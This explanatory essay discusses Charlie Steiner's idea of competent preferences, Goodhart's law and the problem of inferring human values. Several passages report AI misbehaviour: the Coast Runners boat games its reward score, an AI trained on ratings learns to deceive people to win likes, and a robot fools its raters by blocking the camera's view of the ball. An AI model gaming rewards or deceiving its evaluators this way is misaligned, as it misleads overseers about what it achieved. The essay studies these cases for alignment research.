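# Charlie Steiner's "Competent Preferences" and which human preferences deserve to count

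## What is a competent preference, and what problem was the idea meant to solve?

A competent preference is one that helps an observer predict the person who has it, enough to justify the complexity it adds to the observer's model of that person. Charlie Steiner introduced the term on 2 September 2021 in "Competent Preferences", a post on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing AI safety. According to his LessWrong profile, *Charlie Steiner*, he has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and has done independent work on value learning. He told the Future of Life Institute, for its page *Charlie Steiner*, that he hopes to turn conceptual progress on value learning into experiments with present-day language models.

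Value learning is the research problem of building an AI that infers what people value and acts on it. Nobody has managed to write down everything people care about in a form a program could follow, but a program might be able to learn it from what people do and say. Steiner was concerned with a difficulty that comes from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart's original remark, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. In the looser version now common, optimising a measure that used to track what you want tends to break the link between the two. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* has the story of a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and began turning out large numbers of tiny ones.

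Steiner's running example is a dolphin pool where the trainers wanted clean water, so they gave the dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought. The dolphins learned to hoard trash and rip it up before delivery, since a plastic bag torn into ten scraps earned ten fish instead of one. The real case was a little different. Eveleth's *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* describes a dolphin at Marine Life Oceanarium in Gulfport, Mississippi, who hid her finds under a rock and traded them in small pieces whenever a trainer came by. Kelly was the only dolphin there to work this out. The staff found her stash when they drained the pool.

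### True Values, and why they make value learning look hopeless

In the dolphin example, nobody disputes what the trainers wanted. Steiner asks what happens when we apply the same reasoning to an AI that still has to find out what people want.

The usual way of doing so, which he calls Absolute Goodhart, starts by supposing that a person has one fixed set of "True Values", V, that ranks every possible state of the world. The AI has learned an approximation, U. The two agree well in everyday conditions, but they can stop agreeing when the AI optimises for U. For example, suppose the head of a school wants pupils to get a general education and judges progress by a test of 100 questions. Some of the pupils with the best marks were lucky, so selecting on marks selects for luck as well as learning. The most extreme marks may also come from schools that are odd in other ways, where the usual connection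 between marks and education never held. And a school can raise marks directly by drilling the 100 answers and teaching nothing else. Steiner builds on Scott Garrabrant's 2017 taxonomy of such failures.

These failures can happen even when U is a good approximation, because a powerful optimiser will push the world towards the states that score highest on U, and those are likely to include states where the gap between U and our values is large. An AI that learns values is itself a complicated proxy, so the argument applies to it however well it has learned. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of his sequence, Steiner says that on this picture our values are "a nigh-infinitely hard target to hit", missing it is bad, and the whole project seems doomed.

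The assumption behind V is common. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists theses that most approaches to alignment combine in some way. One is that an AI is aligned to a person when it acts to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. This requires the person to have definite preferences.

Steiner's answer is that humans have no V, not even one hidden in the brain. To ascribe any values to a human, an observer has to decide which physical system counts as the person, what surroundings to consider them in, how to read wants from a body and its behaviour, what to do when the person says different things on different days, and how to extend the result to situations nobody has met. No set of answers is privileged, and different sets can give very different values. For example, two observers of a reluctant heroin addict can agree on all the data, including every dose the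 addict takes and every regret the addict voices, and still one can conclude that the addict wants heroin and the other that the addict wants to be free of it. Steiner attributes the difference to how they model the addict.

One reader objected in the comments that preferences may vary with surroundings without much harm. If a person likes apples in the ancestral environment and Doritos in the modern one, the reader argued, the AI should check which environment the person is in and consult their preferences about which one to live in. Steiner replied that people are incoherent and sometimes irrational even within a single environment, so dividing life into smaller settings only moves the problem into those settings.

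Another reader raised what seems the better objection, that everything on Steiner's list shows good values are hard to infer, but none of it shows that they do not exist. Goodhart's law also works as a warning whether or not V exists, since proxies that fail even when there is a true answer to approximate are unlikely to do better when there is none. Steiner took this as a sign that he had been unclear. He said his target was the naive practice of assuming a utility function (a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how good it is) and then judging the AI against it. He wanted to know how to talk about misalignment formally without such a unique standard. That is a more modest claim than saying True Values do not exist, and it is enough to motivate what he does next. Under the Absolute Goodhart picture, the only answer to a designer who asks what would count as success is to find V.

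Steiner makes these arguments in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts: "Introduction to Reducing Goodhart", "Competent Preferences", "Goodhart Ethology", "Models Modeling Models" and "Goodhart: Endgame". The title is a pun, because he wants both to lessen the problem and to reduce it in the scientific sense, by explaining how it arises from more basic facts about people and the models we make of them. The first four posts appeared between 26 August and 2 November 2021, by the dates on LessWrong. On 20 August 2022 Steiner announced a thorough rewrite of the sequence. The posts keep their original dates, so some of the comments may refer to wording that he has since changed.

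### The definition

"Competent Preferences" opens by asking why anyone believes in Goodhart's law. Steiner answers that the evidence is a collection of stories like the one about the dolphins, each of which we understand through a simple model. The dolphin model tracks perhaps three things: how much trash is in the pool, whether a dolphin is delivering some, and whether it has just got a fish. Within that model, it is very easy to say that the trainers want the pool clean. The model works and takes little computation, though it is far from the most accurate one possible of a dolphin trainer. A predictor with unlimited computing power would not need to mention wants at all.

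When people say that an incentive backfired, they are comparing the outcome with wants they have already inferred from a model. This works well when there is one obvious model to use. Steiner introduced competence to make sense of the cases where there isn't. A preference's competence is how well it is supported by the process of modelling the person. He describes the idea as a "souped-up Bayesian version" of revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. He also calls it a stepping-stone, and warns readers to look out for steps that need "magic", his word for something that should be possible but that nobody knows how to do.

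Steiner's example is preferring two bananas to one. If you competently prefer two, someone who models you as an agent with that preference can predict what you will do across a wide range of contexts, especially those you are likely to meet in ordinary life. They can predict what you will pick at breakfast or after a long walk without needing a separate explanation for each choice.

Now suppose you say you prefer two bananas, but you would have said the opposite if you had read the arguments for and against in a different order or if the question had been worded differently. Other people much like you disagree with you about it, and assuming you have this preference doesn't help explain your others. Steiner says such a preference is incompetent, even though you sincerely report it. Because your answer depends on order and wording, an observer must keep adding conditions to the model until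 its predictions stop failing. Because similar people disagree with you, what the observer has learned about them doesn't help predict your choice. And because the preference explains nothing else, it is worth including in the model only if it improves predictions of your banana choices enough to justify the added complexity.

We can say that someone prefers two bananas without having a theory of everything they do. Steiner compares this with physics. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, is not fundamental, as the Standard Model of particle physics aims to be. It becomes inaccurate when a gas is very dense or very cold, but within its range it is an excellent guide. On this view, preferences are regularities of the same type. Some fit the evidence better than others, some hold over a wider range of situations, and some turn out to have an easy explanation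 that involves no agent. They also don't all belong to one model. In "Models Modeling Models", Steiner points out that "I like dancing" treats dancing as a chunk of the day, like taking the bus, while "I like tasting sugar" belongs to a close-up picture of bodily sensations that last a few seconds. The word "like" means something slightly different in each sentence. He concludes that we have many models of a person that, like the gas law, work within a limited range, but no theory of everything.

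### A score in bits

Steiner suggests one way to make the idea more exact. Take a whole model of a person, and over some stretch of time compute

competence = bits of prediction gained − bits needed to describe the model.

A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. The subtraction guards against overfitting, since a complex enough model can fit any record without predicting anything new. The preferences in the best-scoring model would be the person's most competent ones, provided the model is agent-shaped, meaning it contains something that plays the role of preferences and choices.

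Steiner gives no numbers, so this example is invented. A person chooses 200 times between a plate with one banana and a plate with two. An observer who knows nothing about the person can do no better than give each option even odds, and so needs one bit to record each choice, or 200 in all. An observer whose model assigns probability p to the actual choice needs log₂(1/p) bits to record it, so a confident prediction takes few bits when it is right and many when it is wrong. Suppose the model "prefers two bananas, and acts on it at a certain rate" takes 20 bits to write down.

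If the person takes two bananas 95% of the time, the model uses about 0.07 bits to record each of the 190 expected choices and 4.3 bits for each of the 10 unexpected ones. The total is roughly 57 bits instead of 200. That saves about 143 bits, and subtracting the penalty of 20 leaves a score of about +123. If the person takes two bananas only 55% of the time, recording the choices takes 198.6 bits, which saves 1.4 bits and gives a score of about −18.6.

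The second person does lean slightly towards two bananas, but their score is negative because an observer gains fewer bits from knowing this over the 200 choices than the 20 bits it takes to state it. For the score to reach zero, a person would have to take the two bananas about 68% of the time.

Two of the quantities in this sum depend on the observer's choices. One is the stretch of time. The person at 55% would break even after nearly 2,800 choices, and the person at 95% needs only 28, so a preference can be incompetent over a month and competent over a decade. Steiner specifies only "some timescale." The other is the 20-bit penalty, which depends on the language the observer uses to write models down. Steiner acknowledges this in a footnote to the fourth post, allowing for a finite amount of shuffling, comparable to the choice of a prior (the probabilities one starts from before seeing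 evidence). The observer's choices probably matter little when the score is +123, but near zero they determine whether the preference counts as competent.

A high score on a narrow record can mislead in another way. Suppose the two bananas were always on the right-hand plate. Then "takes whatever is on the right" fits the 200 choices as well as "prefers two bananas", and if both descriptions are the same length, both score +123. More choices with the same layout cannot distinguish the two, but swapping the plates on half the occasions can. If the person takes two bananas 95% of the time wherever they lie, the right-hand plate gets exactly half the choices, the habit predicts no better than the coin, and its score falls to −20. This is why the definition requires prediction across a wide range of contexts.

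### What competence does not measure

In Steiner's sense, a person can have a competent preference without being good at anything, including getting or even describing what they want. "Goodhart Ethology" gives an example. OpenAI trained a program to play Coast Runners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's score as the reward. The boat learned to drive in a small circle, repeatedly collecting the same three power-ups while crashing and on fire, and never finished the race. The programmers' preference for winning was still competent, because the more useful and accurate model is that they wanted the boat to win and misjudged what the reward would do. That model is better even though choosing that reward is, on its face, a little evidence that they did not care about winning.

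Competence also doesn't measure how much a preference matters to the person. Someone may care deeply about a value they are still vague about, and trade bananas with perfect consistency. Their banana preference is the more competent one, because competence depends on how useful a preference is for predicting the person, regardless of how they feel about it. Steiner accepts this up to a point, but he doubts that a preference can be very important if it is basically worthless for predicting someone.

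He leaves that as a question, and the arithmetic above gives some reason to hesitate over the answer he seems to expect. A yes-or-no choice that a person faces five times in a lifetime can save an observer at most five bits, however strong the person's feelings or consistent their choices. A preference about whether to marry, or about how to die, could therefore never offset a 20-bit penalty through such choices alone. It would also have to help explain what the person says, plans, saves for or worries about. Often it will, and then Steiner's doubt is reasonable, because it is hard to believe in a supposedly deep value that affects none of those things. But a score that counted only choices would favour preferences that people act on often.

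Finally, a preference can be competent without ever being satisfied. A reader of the post asked what it would mean for an AI to violate "prefers two bananas over one" if that preference is competent because it predicts correctly at different times of day, and even after anti-banana propaganda. Would the AI have made a wrong prediction, or would the rule not have applied? Steiner answered that he meant only that the person wanted two bananas and got one.

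He then raised a harder version of the worry. If predictive power is what counts, an observer might do better with the preference "two bananas, except when the AI gives them one", which more closely matches how many bananas the person ends up with. Preferences that bend like this to fit whatever happens would be very hard for an AI to violate. He replied that preferences are part of a model of the world, and that their competence depends on how predictive and efficient the whole model is. Such a model can already include the fact that the AI hands out one banana at a time, so adding that fact to the person's preferences makes the model longer without improving its predictions of their behavior. Someone who has only ever received one banana at a time can still competently prefer two, if the hypothesis that they want two helps explain how they have reacted, such as by asking for another or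 offering to swap something for it.

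## Can prediction and simplicity alone show what a person wants?

Steiner's score rewards a model for predicting a person and penalises it for length. Readers of his introduction had already asked whether, if a person's behaviour doesn't settle what they value, there is no answer to find or the answer is only hard to find. That question bears on whether prediction and simplicity are enough.

The reader who thought Steiner had shown only the difficulty described it as a problem of fitting a model. In this description, "an agent with these goals and beliefs" is a family of models, and the goals are adjustable settings. No setting will reproduce a real person exactly, which nobody disputes. It would be more interesting if no setting predicted the person well enough, but the reader found no argument for that in the post, and Steiner's reply didn't give one.

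The reader who brought up apples and Doritos had already noted that the environment people want to live in may depend on the one they live in now. A modern person might want to move to a transformed future that would have frightened the same person in ancestral times. The reader thought this no worse than wanting an orange whenever you hold an apple and an apple whenever you hold an orange. Steiner's reply about smaller settings applies here too, because however finely the reader divides up a life, someone eventually has to infer preferences directly from what a sometimes irrational person does.

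A third reader wrote that we obviously value some things, and asked how V relates to coherent extrapolated volition. This is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The reader suggested that if the two differ, we could optimise for extrapolated volition and call that V. The reply was that extrapolated volition is not a utility function and is "mostly poetry", and that we have values in the ordinary sense but no single function from which every deviation is bad.

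In a later discussion, someone told Steiner that there seems to be a fact about what a person wants overall. Steiner was unpersuaded, partly because nobody can fit a unique combination of rationality and utility function to human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), and it applies directly to a score that combines prediction and simplicity.

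### Why any desire fits any behaviour

Their person lives in a world of states and has a fixed set of actions. A policy, π, lists the action the person takes in every state. A reward function, R, gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, including their biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain the person if

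p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, and so can predict what the person would do in every situation. The observer would learn nothing more by watching for longer.

Even then, any reward function can explain the policy, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. So whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible, where regret is the value lost by not acting in the best way for that reward function.

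This is not very surprising, since a planner that ignores its input is an odd thing to believe in. The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and then looks at three absurd explanations:

- The person wants nothing, and an indifferent planner produces π regardless. The reward function is zero everywhere.
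- The person wants exactly what they do. The reward function gives 1 to whatever action π prescribes and 0 to all others, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Someone who drops a banana on the way to the table wanted to drop it.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails. The reward function is the greedy one with its sign reversed, and an anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward.

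All three are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Suppose you have the shortest program that describes a planner and reward function explaining the person. Applying the planner to the reward function gives π, so a program for π only has to be slightly longer. A few more instructions are enough to build any of the three absurd explanations from π.

The length of the added instructions depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the code for the sensible explanation is "0" and the code for every other explanation is enormously long. In most standard languages, though, the added instructions are short, because picking the highest number from a list takes only a loop and a comparison.

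The sensible explanation also has a reversed twin. Define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The twin predicts everything the sensible explanation does and is about as long, but in it the person wants the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include detailed facts about human error. For example, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this claim about length as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible" to prove it with, but the argument from the reversed twin doesn't depend on it.

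Counting running time as well as length does not help. The paper's appendix shows that the indifferent explanation runs about as fast as the policy itself.

### The person who wants one banana

In the banana example, the hypothesis "prefers two bananas, and acts on it at a certain rate" scored +123. Suppose the hypothesis "prefers one banana, and picks the wrong plate at that rate" takes 3 more bits to write down. It makes identical predictions, so it scores +120.

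The score still ranks the sensible model first, by 3 bits. Swapping the plates could distinguish the preference from a habit of going right, but no experiment can separate these two models, so the gap is still 3 bits after a million choices. A Bayesian would treat that as odds of 8 to 1, which leaves an observer choosing between the two with a one-in-nine chance that the person has been trying to get fewer bananas. The 3 bits also depend on the observer's language, so another observer might find a smaller gap, or one that favors the other model.

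Steiner's requirement that a preference help explain a person's other preferences gives some protection against models that reverse what the person wants. Someone who wanted one banana and kept taking two by mistake would probably put one back. A model that reverses only the banana preference needs an explanation for why this never happens, and each such explanation adds bits to the model. But a model that reverses everything the person wants needs to specify the reversal only once. That reversal also applies to speech, because speaking is part of the policy. If the person says "I wanted two", then under this model they wanted to say something else and failed again.

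The indifferent explanation, "Takes the larger plate 95% of the time", includes no preference. If leaving out the preference saves 2 bits, this explanation scores +125, higher than the other two.

### Steiner's two filters

Besides scoring models on prediction and simplicity, Steiner requires them to be agent-shaped and wants them to have "some semblance of human limitations". For example, it is physically possible for him to make the movements that would lead to a cure for cancer. If a model included every physically possible action among his options, it would wrongly attribute to him a preference for cancer, because he doesn't make those movements.

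On a natural reading, requiring an explanation to model the person as an agent rules out the indifferent explanation, because nothing in it plays the role of a preference. The greedy explanation passes because it includes preferences and choices that follow from them. The reversed explanation also passes, unless "agent" already means something that tends to get what it wants.

A filter based on human limitations could rule out the greedy explanation, since no human always does exactly what they want. But the filter would need more than a list of available actions, which is all Steiner's cancer example requires, because everything the greedy person does is available to them. It would have to account for the fact that people forget, misjudge and drop things, and for when they are likely to do so. To rule out the reversed twin, it would also have to account for the fact that people succeed at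 some of what they attempt.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that nobody can deduce from observations alone. Some human limitations are ordinary facts about behaviour that psychologists can measure, such as how many digits a person can repeat back. But whether someone who stops after seven digits has reached a limit or lost interest depends on what they were trying to do, and according to the theorem, behaviour can't settle that.

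The person debating with Steiner had a better answer. They argued that the theorem covers only inferences from behaviour, but we also know that humans evolved, and we can study their brains. Steiner replied that we can infer what people want from evolution only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want.

An example in the appendix of Armstrong and Mindermann tests whether examining a brain would show what a person wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two desires are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could look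 at the code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are high or when they are low. That would show which desire she has, provided that variables with names like "probability of winning" mean what they appear to mean. The variables in a brain have no labels, so reading one also requires interpretation.

The theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity alone don't identify a person's True Values. It doesn't show that those values are missing, so the reader who objected to that claim was right. Nor does it show that people are wrong about what others want. We judge this all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that humans share assumptions they did not learn from observation. But people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their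 minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

Steiner admits that his filters are unfinished. He calls the definition of the agent-shaped set "somewhat magical", and for available actions he tells the reader to use common sense for now. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he says that choosing a model should involve learning how humans want to be modelled, instead of deriving one from principles chosen without regard to humans. He therefore proposes learning the assumptions from people instead of trying to get them from prediction and simplicity alone.

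### Can a program recognise an agent?

Other researchers have tried to make "agent-shaped" precise enough to compute. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone better than the theory that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "starts heating when the room is too cold" and "wants the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a strong go-playing program, "wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its internal weights.

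In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They call a system a device if it is best described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if it is best described by a goal. An observer starts with even odds, watches what the system does, and updates by Bayes' rule according to how well each type of description predicts its behavior.

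They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depends on the triangle's last move and whatever is directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules, before allowing for error. In the agent models, the triangle's goal is to reach one of the four balloons, and it usually takes a best step towards it. The table gives the number of bits needed to record each path under each kind of model, and the method favours the kind that needs fewer.

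| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Followed the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon is encouraging because the method recognised a goal in something that pursued it badly. But the result for the switching triangle depended on which agent models the researchers allowed. The 43.7 bits come from models that can change goals along the way. With a fixed goal, the figure rises to 132.9 bits and the triangle counts as a device. People often change their minds, so a method for finding human preferences would need an assumption about how often an agent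 can change goals.

The method also cannot rule out the reversed banana-lover. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent's error rate to be anything from 0 to 1 and favour no value in advance. With only two plates, someone who wants two bananas and errs 5% of the time behaves exactly like someone who wants one and errs 95% of the time. The formula gives both goals the same probability, so even the 3-bit advantage disappears.

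A later measure, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), has the same symmetry. It is based on how much better you can predict something's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, the researchers take the most random behaviour that achieves it, to assume as little as possible, and then keep whichever level predicts best. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. For the goal of getting cheese, a mouse that always goes towards it scores 1 bit, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28. MacDermott and colleagues discuss this symmetry and suggest that one could make the score negative whenever the behaviour does worse than chance. That would distinguish the two mice, but only by assuming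 that a creature which reliably misses the cheese doesn't want it.

The greedy explanation also comes back under this measure, because anything that behaves predictably can get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The researchers avoid this by leaving the thing's own actions out of the list of things it might care about, so somebody has to decide what goes on the list.

They tried the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero, as it should. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the real goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying. But when the program searched for whichever goal fitted best, the score stayed high, because the agent kept heading for the nearest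 target squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. By this measure, a person who would be happy with any seat on the bus but always takes the nearest one would seem to want that seat in particular.

In both sets of experiments, the researchers knew what the world contained and what the agent could do in it. The mistakes in these models are also mostly random, whereas human biases push in particular directions. Orseau and colleagues left open how well their probabilities match human judgements of what counts as an agent. Computing MacDermott and colleagues' score also requires running other behaviour in the same environment to see what happens, which nobody can do with a person's life.

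## What should an AI do when competent preferences conflict or are missing?

Suppose a person wants bacon and wants to stay slim. Both preferences help an observer predict what the person buys, eats and regrets, so both are competent, but on many mornings no breakfast satisfies both. On those mornings, an AI that rejected any plan violating a competent preference would have to reject every breakfast. Steiner uses this case in "Competent Preferences" to show why such a check isn't enough. He says any future for the universe goes wrong according to some preference.

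Often, though, nearly all the evidence is on one side. An observer can predict the dolphin trainers' behavior much better by assuming they wanted a clean pool than a pool full of small scraps. Steiner calls a competent preference one-sided when it has no serious competent rival. If an AI's plan violates such a preference, that is good evidence of a mistake, even if the AI knows little about what else the person wants.

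To find these preferences, an AI has to recognise when two preferences conflict, which Steiner admits in a footnote is not trivial. For example, wanting bacon may belong to a model of the next mouthful that doesn't represent the person's weight, while wanting to stay slim belongs to a model of the next year. The AI also has to exclude reversed models, such as one in which the trainers wanted a dirty pool and kept failing to get one. Reversed models predict just as well, so if they counted as serious rivals, no preference would be one-sided.

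The boat that circled for power-ups in Coast Runners is an easy case, because no other serious preference conflicted with the programmers' preference for winning. They were wrong about what the program would do, and Steiner thinks this is the most common type of failure in AI. In such cases, one-sided competent preferences and True Values lead to the same conclusion.

Steiner contrasts the boat with a program trained to maximise its score in Breakout, an Atari game about knocking out bricks with a ball. The program becomes very good at the game. It goes for the farther bricks first because they are worth more points, even if the people watching would rather it finished the round quickly. But the score is a safe enough guide, because the program can't leave the game and nothing it can do there is terrible. Steiner doesn't expect this confinement to help with an AI that acts in the real world.

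### Likes, and plans that nobody can judge

Suppose an AI learns what is good from people's ratings. People press a "like" button when they approve of something, and the AI learns to predict the presses. If it understands the world well enough, it will learn that deceiving people can also get the button pressed, and it may deceive them if it chooses actions by predicted presses. *Goodhart: Endgame* mentions a robot that people were training to pick up a ball. It fooled the people rating it by putting its hand between the camera and the ball.

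Judged by competent preferences, the robot correctly counts as a failure, since the trainers wanted it to pick up the ball and it didn't. This standard is less helpful for explaining what went wrong in the learning. The AI found regularities in what people like and acted on them, which sounds a lot like learning values. Steiner says its mistake was to treat people as arbitrary physical systems rather than as fallible agents with beliefs and desires. A model of fallible agents may be worse at predicting button presses, but it can represent the difference between a good outcome and one that people have been tricked into calling good.

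This is a problem for a score that rewards prediction. If the record contains only button presses, the model that best predicts presses may well score highest. To be chosen, the model of fallible agents needs either a record of much more of what people do, including how they react when they discover the trick, or a rule that admits only models of that type.

The other difficulty is a plan that violates no competent preference. Suppose an AI uses people's ratings of events as good or bad to design the best event it can. It proposes something so strange that similar people disagree about it, and each person's opinion depends on which arguments they heard first. By definition, nobody has a competent preference against the plan. Steiner thinks an AI is unlikely to arrive at such a plan by chance. He expects it to happen after designers have patched the AI to avoid manipulating people and to avoid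 plans people would clearly reject, because the plans left are the ones people can't evaluate.

Steiner gives destructive uploading as an example of a question people may be unable to judge. It copies a mind into a computer by a process that destroys the original. Whether a person thinks it is good for them might depend on the order in which they read certain books. If an AI recommended it, he expects people's reactions to depend largely on whether they trusted the AI.

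Steiner says that we care how an AI interprets us and how it resolves conflicts between our preferences, and that we doubt an AI trained on ratings has done either in a way we would accept. Studying its plan may not tell us whether it has, just as an ordinary chess player who competently wants to win may be unable to evaluate a plan proposed by Garry Kasparov. Steiner wants to explain this doubt without saying that a trustworthy AI would serve our True Values even when we couldn't follow its reasoning. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he concedes that replacing True Values with one-sided competent preferences "struggles to capture what we think is bad behavior" when an AI learns from ratings or by predicting people.

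### Preferences about how to be modelled

Steiner therefore relies on meta-preferences, by which he means preferences about how one's preferences are inferred, modelled or reconciled. An observer infers them, like other preferences, from what people say and do, and they too can be narrow or conflict with each other.

In an earlier talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner asked what it means to say that a smoker wants to quit. It might mean that the smoker would take a pill that stopped them smoking, or that they feel and talk about quitting in certain ways. It might also mean that, if someone were training a superhuman AI, the smoker would try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. He said that these meanings share a pattern but not an essence.

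Meta-preferences can also settle conflicts. Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar, and he finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar continually. An AI that planned his life that way would satisfy one of his competent preferences but mishandle the conflict. Steiner also imagines an AI that settles every moral dilemma that looks evenly balanced by choosing whichever answer leads to more paperclips. Each decision might look defensible alone, but people would still object to how the AI made them.

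On this approach, the answer about bacon depends on the person. Someone who regards the craving as a weakness and someone who thinks they worry too much about their weight want an AI to treat the craving differently. If the AI can't tell which view the person holds, competence alone won't decide the matter, because both wants are competent.

A reader of the fourth post thought Steiner could say nearly all of this without mentioning models. The reader wrote that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, where you can save several people by killing one, "I don't like killing people" conflicts with "I like saving lives". The reader called this a subagent perspective, which treats a mind as several smaller agents with their own aims.

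Steiner accepted the rephrasing but thought the comparison with subagents was shallow. You can describe a thermostat with several models, and reconciling them may look a bit like bargaining, but the models don't bargain on their own behalf. He also wouldn't settle the trolley problem by pushing the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. People who talk about subagents usually imagine a couple of dozen mostly distinct ones, while he imagines something like 10,000 overlapping models. The reader replied that there had been a misunderstanding, since Steiner was thinking about how an AI would model a person and the reader was thinking about how human motivation works. The reader saw a conceptual parallel between the two discussions.

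For bacon and slimness, the two ways of talking are nearly equivalent, but they differ when the disagreement is between observers. Two people can interpret the same addict differently without having found two parts of the addict that want different things, and then there may be no inner conflict to resolve.

### Is this circular?

An AI needs a model of a person to infer their meta-preferences, but it is supposed to use those meta-preferences to choose the model. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner writes, "This is self-referential. I think that's acceptable."

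Steiner's *New year, new research agenda post* (2022) sketches how such a procedure might run, assuming unlimited computing power:

1. The AI produces a huge variety of predictive models of the world, each with some claim about what the person values.
2. It scores them by rules, which might begin with prediction against complexity, as competence does. People also label some of the data. If Steiner labels a scene of himself dancing as good, models that infer something valuable from that scene gain points.
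3. It combines the models, by further rules, to rate possible plans.
4. It looks for inferred preferences about the modelling itself, changes the rules slightly to respect them, and starts again.

Suppose that in the first round the AI predicts a smoker's behavior well by modelling them as someone who wants cigarettes, but also infers that the smoker wants to be modelled as addicted. In the next round, it can give the desire for cigarettes less weight. The initial score is therefore only a starting point, and in each later round the AI uses the meta-preferences it inferred in the round before.

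That makes the procedure possible to run in principle, but it doesn't guarantee a good result, because the result depends on the starting rules. For example, the smoker's wish to quit might never score well enough to change anything if those rules counted only purchases, but it might change them in the first round if they also counted speech. Steiner accepts some dependence on the starting point as unavoidable, since deciding to learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution is already a choice about how to model humans.

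The talk compared the process to water flowing downhill. The water might collect in a nearby lake, which stands for a person who is still recognisably human but a little more consistent. Or it might reach the ocean, where many different agents end up alike and little of the original person survives. A commenter mentioned a theory that agents who follow their meta-preferences may become obsessed with a single goal. Steiner also worried that people sometimes change in sudden jumps, making it harder to say which end states are nearby. He expected to keep finding problems for a while, and the later sketch doesn't explain how an AI could recognise that it is heading for the ocean.

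### The meal that one model loves

Steiner proposes Relative Goodhart as a version of Goodhart's law that doesn't rely on True Values. He compares one model of what a person values with other models, above all the ones that come naturally to us when we think a question through in words, rather than comparing a proxy with True Values. Under this version of the law, making the world extremely good by one interpretation of human values will often make it bad by others. He considers this an advance because we don't know the True Values, whereas with models, he says, "nothing there is unknowable".

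To use this, an AI has to identify where its models agree. Steiner calls that range the domain of validity of our preferences, and he thinks people have a meta-preference for keeping the world inside it. Situations where two models completely disagree about what a person wants are outside the domain, even if the models always predict the same actions. A reversed model disagrees with the ordinary one about what the person wants in every situation, so including it would leave no domain. Steiner therefore compares only *reasonable* models, and meta-preferences have to help decide which models are reasonable.

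He illustrates the danger with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a meal 2 out of 10, and the last rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is

(9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8,

while the median, the middle value, is 2. Suppose there is also a familiar meal that all ten models rate 8. An AI that goes by the average serves the strange meal, and one that goes by the median serves the familiar one. Giving the odd model less weight doesn't help much. As long as it has more than about 0.6% of the total, the strange meal still has the higher average. And an AI that can search through millions of meals will probably find one that some model wildly overrates.

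The median is not quite what Steiner wants either. If the tenth model had rated the meal −1,000, the median would still be 2, and the AI would have ignored a severe warning. He suggests penalising a plan when some models rate it far above the rest, or giving pessimistic ratings more weight than optimistic ones, but he doesn't say how much more. Using the lowest rating may be sensible with ten models, but with 10,000, at least one will almost always rate the plan very low.

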